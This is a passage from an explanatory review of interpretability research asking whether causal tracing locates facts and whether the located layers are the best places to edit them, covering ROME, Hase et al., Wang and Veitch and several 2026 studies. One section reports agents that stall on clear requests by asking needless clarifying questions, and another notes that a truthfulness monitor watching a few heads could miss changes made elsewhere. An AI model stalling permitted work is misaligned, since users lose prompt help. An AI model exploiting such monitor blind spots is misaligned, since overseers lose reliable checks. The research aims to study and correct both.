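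The guarantee doesn't remove biases shared by the whole data set. If every watch in the examples were on a wrist, the search would probably select the wrist neurons in every run, and they would be certified. Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced all of their examples, a far larger change than these certificates cover. Certified circuits overlapped more than ordinary ones when the search was repeated on different kinds of pictures, so they may be more robust than the guarantee implies.

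Even when a search gives a stable answer, another location may pass the same tests. In the XOR network with two neurons for "A or B", a search that always picked the first neuron would be stable, but the second would also pass.

### Whether one answer is needed

One pragmatic reply, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, is that an explanation needs only to predict a network's behaviour or help people control it, so several explanations can be acceptable at once. They cite Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who defended DAS by arguing that its results were useful for prediction and control even if they came from unusual pathways. Similarly, in physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

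Stricter tests might narrow the candidates to a single explanation. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't do this in the toy networks, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues think it more promising to require an explanation to account for the whole network, including a causal reason for ignoring whatever it leaves out. Another option is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. No one has yet shown that either requirement leaves only one explanation in a language model.

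Since 2025, Chen and colleagues and Yavuz have both found rival locations in pretrained language models, which weakens the objection that toy networks are misleading. However, the models were small and the tasks were narrow. Larger models, or models that are very confident of their answers, may have fewer rival locations.

How much this matters depends on what the location is for. Someone building a monitor for false statements needs only one direction that keeps working on new inputs, and it doesn't matter if a second direction works equally well. Someone who claims to have found the model's own concept of truth has to rule out the alternatives, and someone who wants to delete a concept has to find every copy of it.

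## Whether the located place is the best place to edit

People who want to delete or change what a model knows seem to need a correct location most. Editing the layer where a fact was located has often not worked best, though we would expect it to if the network held the fact in that layer. Researchers have mostly tested this on facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in, rather than on single concepts.

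### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the place where a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs:

1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations. It should answer "Seattle".
2. Run the same prompt with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The model usually loses the answer.
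3. Repeat the noisy run, but put the saved activations back at one word and one layer. Measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

The recovery is the indirect effect of the restored activations:

indirect effect = P(answer, with noise and one state restored) − P(answer, with noise).

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Most of this seemed to come from the MLP blocks, since restoring their output at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a subject and output facts the model has learned about it, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the sentence.

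They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP block ends by multiplying a vector k by a matrix of weights W. ROME treats this step as a lookup, in which k is the key for the subject and Wk is the value stored under it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the key over several short texts that end in "Space Needle". It then uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally, it changes the weights so that the old key gives the new value:

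W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys that the block usually receives and helps the edit disturb them as little as possible.

For example, let C and W both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let k = (1, 1) and v = (3, 1). The old value is (1, 1), so the edit has to add (2, 0). The new matrix has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and it turns (1, 1) into (3, 1). The key (1, −1), which is at right angles to k, still gives (1, −1). But the key (1, 0), which overlaps with k, now gives (2, 0) instead of (1, 0), so an edit can also change the values for subjects with similar keys.

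ROME worked well in a test on 7,500 false facts. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was rephrased. On questions about similar subjects, it still gave the original answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, close to the 78.1% before editing.

When Meng and colleagues tried the edit at different layers and tokens, it worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, much as the tracing had suggested. They took this as evidence that they knew where and how the model stores facts. But they also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one of these layers cannot show that the fact was stored there before the edit.

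### Tracing one fact at a time

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing a fact predicts where an edit to that fact will succeed. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already got right. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers and then tried ROME separately in nine of the model's 28 layers.

They measured tracing as the share of the lost probability that came back. For one prompt about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it, so a state that raised it to 0.462 would score 0.5. They measured the success of an edit as

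rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means the edit raised this probability as far as possible.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect there. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers. Hase and colleagues then tried to predict the rewrite score from the layer, the tracing effect or both.

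| Information used | Variation in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

This is consistent with the earlier sweep, which averaged over many facts. On average, tracing effects and editing success can both be highest in the middle layers, even if tracing a particular fact gives no information about where to edit it.

The table probably makes the layer look more informative than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the layer's predictive power must come from the last layer's poor results. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and several other goals. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

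Knowing where a fact was located hardly helped with other goals such as erasing or strengthening it, though one might expect location to matter more for these than for writing in a new fact. Tracing was most useful for an artificial task called Fact Forcing, in which the edit must make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Although this task closely resembles tracing, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success. Editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than following the traces.

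### Edits at random places

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked the reverse question, whether a successful edit shows that a behaviour was located where the edit took place.

Wang and Veitch started with an earlier method for making the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, picks the 16 heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and pushes those heads' outputs towards the average for true answers. They found that this worked much better on the chosen heads than on random sets of 16, where it often had no visible effect. This looked like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

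But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to construct the edit, so it may construct poor edits for the other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore used fine-tuning to find the best edit for any given set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads made the model's answers about as truthful and informative as fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer did. Editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone matched the full fine-tuning, though none of the five had a very accurate probe.

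Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit, by itself, provides little or no evidence of location. A stronger claim would require showing that the location is unique, or at least necessary. Anyone hoping to monitor a model's truthfulness through a few heads would need to show this, because otherwise a change elsewhere could alter the model's answers without affecting the monitored heads.

Their result doesn't show that the chosen heads are unimportant in the unedited model, because fine-tuning can install truthfulness in a head that previously had nothing to do with it, just as transplanting weights gave the Craftax agent new goals. The chosen heads also had a small advantage when the model only had to rank fixed answers. Interchange interventions are less likely to succeed by accident than fine-tuned edits, because they insert activations from a real input and must produce a predicted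 answer. But Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping activations along a badly chosen direction can still produce a misleading success. For both methods, a comparison with random locations is useful, provided that each location gets the best edit available.

### How researchers choose layers now

Causal tracing remains a common way to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose a group of neighbouring layers in each of six models. In Qwen3, the layer with the strongest effect moved from 8 to 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions, so a location found in one version of a model may be wrong for the next. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces general rules, such as formulas, and particular instances of them. In GPT-J, the formulas and their descriptions had the strongest effects in layers 2–4, and the instances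 in layers 13–15. The paper's method edits different layers for each.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that tracing can be a poor guide even to the layer that works best on average. They edited facts in every layer and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for all of them. The table shows the accuracy of the edits on the WikiBio data set, where the single layer fell furthest behind.

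| Layer edited | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.890 | 0.930 |
| Best single layer for all facts | 0.826 | 0.854 |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 0.689 | 0.682 |

The first two rows also show that perfectly locating each fact could raise accuracy by at most 6 to 8 percentage points over a well-chosen fixed layer on this data set, and by less than 3 on most of the others. Datta and colleagues also found good layers without tracing, first through trial edits on other data and then, with less computation, from gradients that involve both the old and the new answer.

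Two other papers are more favourable to tracing. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* is one of them.

This 2026 paper edits Gemma3, a model that handles both text and images. On a detailed test of whether edits carry over to related inputs, layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0, compared with 70.9 for the last three layers and 76.3 for layers chosen separately for each input. But the traced layers scored lowest of the three on a similar test of whether edits leave other knowledge unchanged.

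In the other study, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced facts in a model that answers spoken questions. They report that layers and words with larger tracing effects also gave better edits, but their numbers support this only weakly. They tested the three highest-ranked layers in each of four settings, and the top-ranked layer gave the best edit in two of them. In one setting, the third-ranked layer scored 63.9 and the first only 56.5. This comparison included no layers with small tracing effects, so it doesn't show whether edits there fail, as they should if tracing is a useful guide.

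### The same layers in a different kind of model

The relationship between tracing and editing also varies between models. Park and Jo (2026) studied masked diffusion models in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. These models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides, rather than writing from left to right.

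Park and Jo traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and found the strongest early effects in the familiar early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. They then edited four neighbouring layers at a time across the whole model and compared how well the edits worked with the size of the tracing effects. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked well in later layers that had small tracing effects.

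The high figure for LLaDA doesn't overturn the result from GPT-J. Park and Jo used different facts for tracing and editing, so they could compare only averages for each group of layers. Tracing one fact in LLaDA may still be little help in choosing where to edit that fact.

A good location was also not enough to make an edit work. Edits to LLaDA succeeded 92% of the time for one-token answers but only 27% for four-token answers. In Llama 3, an ordinary model of similar size, success fell only from 98% to 89%. LLaDA did worse on longer answers because the editing method optimised for fully blank answers, not for the partly filled ones that appear while it writes. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation raised four-token success to 73%, without changing which layers were edited.

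### Agents that ask unnecessary questions

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tested localised editing on a behaviour instead of a fact. They gave AI agents short requests, such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam", and a list of three items. The agents often asked which item the user meant, even when only one fitted.

The team trained probes in five models to predict whether the agent was about to ask a question or act. They then shifted the activations along the probe's direction at the last token of the prompt. A strong shift turned 72–100% of the unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the model. Random directions almost never did, but the team tested them only with a weaker shift. At that strength, the probe's direction worked in only 12–20% of cases in four of the models.

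The team then trained small additions to the weights to make the correction permanent, either only in the layers around the located decision or in all layers, using the same corrected examples. A model passed if it needed much less correction from a simulated overseer, still asked when a request really was ambiguous, and lost little general ability.

| Model | Questions turned into actions by changing activations | Runs passed, located layers | Runs passed, all layers |
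|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A location that works for a temporary change to the activations can therefore be a bad place for a permanent change to the weights. The one replicated success for localised editing is in Qwen, where training all layers made the model ask too few necessary questions, while training only the located layers avoided this.

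Gemma failed in the opposite way. After training in the located layers, it stopped asking questions, even when it needed to. Training three layers was not enough for it to learn the corrections, and training 8 to 12 layers taught it never to ask. It learned to ask about ambiguous requests and act on clear ones only after training in 18 of its 26 layers. Training the located layers could change whether the model asked, but it seems to have needed training in more of the network to learn when to ask.

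Zavattari and colleagues twice wrote down a rule for predicting which models would benefit from localised editing, and both rules failed on new models. The experiments were small, used an artificial setting, and included only a single run for one of the five models, so they don't show how often localised editing would succeed elsewhere.

### Why tracing and editing can disagree

A network with two blocks shows how an edit can work where nothing was stored. Let s be 1 when the prompt mentions the Space Needle. Both blocks read s and add to a running total, and the model answers "Seattle" if the total is positive and "Paris" if it is negative:

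- block 1 adds 2s
- block 2 adds 0s

The total is 2, so the answer is "Seattle". To trace the fact, we corrupt s to 0 and restore one block's output at a time.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total after restoring its output | 2 | 0 |
| Change in its weight that makes the total −2 | 2 to −2 | 0 to −4 |

Tracing correctly places the fact in block 1, but lowering the weight by 4 in either block 1 or block 2 makes the model answer "Paris". The edit in block 1 replaces the stored answer, while the edit in block 2 overrides it and leaves it in place.

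Hase and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in GPT-J. Information builds up over many layers, and a strong enough edit in one layer may outweigh what the others contribute. They found this surprising, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

An example in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL say that Elon Musk was born in Germany. In the original model, the first sign of South Africa among the ten most likely next words appeared at layer 39 of 48. After the edit, "Germany" was already the most likely word at layer 24. The edited fact therefore seems to reach the output by a different route from the original, though this is only one example.

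Later layers might also undo an edit. Zavattari and colleagues considered this explanation after localised editing failed in OLMo-3, where the located layers were near the middle of the network, with many layers after them. But the rule they based on this idea was one of the two that failed, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

Another possibility is that tracing finds where information passes through a network instead of where the weights store it. In the network with two blocks, suppose we restore the running total after block 2 instead of that block's own output. The total returns to 2 even though block 2 added nothing, because the total includes block 1's contribution. Tracing the MLP blocks separately reduces this problem, but each block's output still depends on what earlier layers pass to it. Researchers also usually restore several neighbouring layers together, which makes the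 location even less precise.

Traces may be unreliable for single facts. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL using three different wordings. The strongest effect was at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". Two wordings of a fact about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. They saw similar patterns with other facts and wordings, though the traces tended to fall in the same region of the model. They say firm conclusions would need a deeper study. If the layer often shifts with the wording, a trace from one wording would be a poor predictor of the best layer to edit, even if the fact had a fixed location.

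Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, reversed the usual order by editing a fact in Gemma-2-2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and then looking for features that had become active or inactive as a result. They tested these features by changing the features' activations in the unedited model. The newly active features raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for features chosen by an ordinary measure of influence. The newly inactive features suppressed the old answer about as well as the ordinary choice, and less well when the team applied a stricter filter. We might expect this if an edit reveals more about what it added than about where the model stored the original fact.

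### What a location is still good for

Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing even though it failed to predict the best layer to edit. In their view, tracing shows where a model's activations carry a fact as it processes a sentence, while editing experiments show where changing the weights has the desired effect. Better results from editing a different layer therefore don't show that tracing was wrong. By the same reasoning, a successful edit may not confirm a location found by tracing.

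Park and Jo's results support this defence. In both diffusion models, they also located facts by two other methods, one based on gradients and one that switched off groups of MLP layers. The results of both methods correlated with those of causal tracing at 0.90 or higher in both models, so the low correlation with editing in Dream is unlikely to be specific to causal tracing.

Tracing has also been of some practical help in choosing where to edit, though more for choosing the token than the layer. It highlighted the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Edits to LLaDA and Dream also worked best there, and much less well after the subject. Hase and colleagues point out that this evidence comes from averages, and that testing it fact by fact would be more convincing.

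Asma Ghandeharioun, one of Hase's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine in *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* that many things about these models seem like they should be true but aren't. One such assumption was that the located place is the best place to edit, and researchers can test this directly for each model. Park and Jo used tracing to study where recall happens, but chose which layers to edit by trying the edits.
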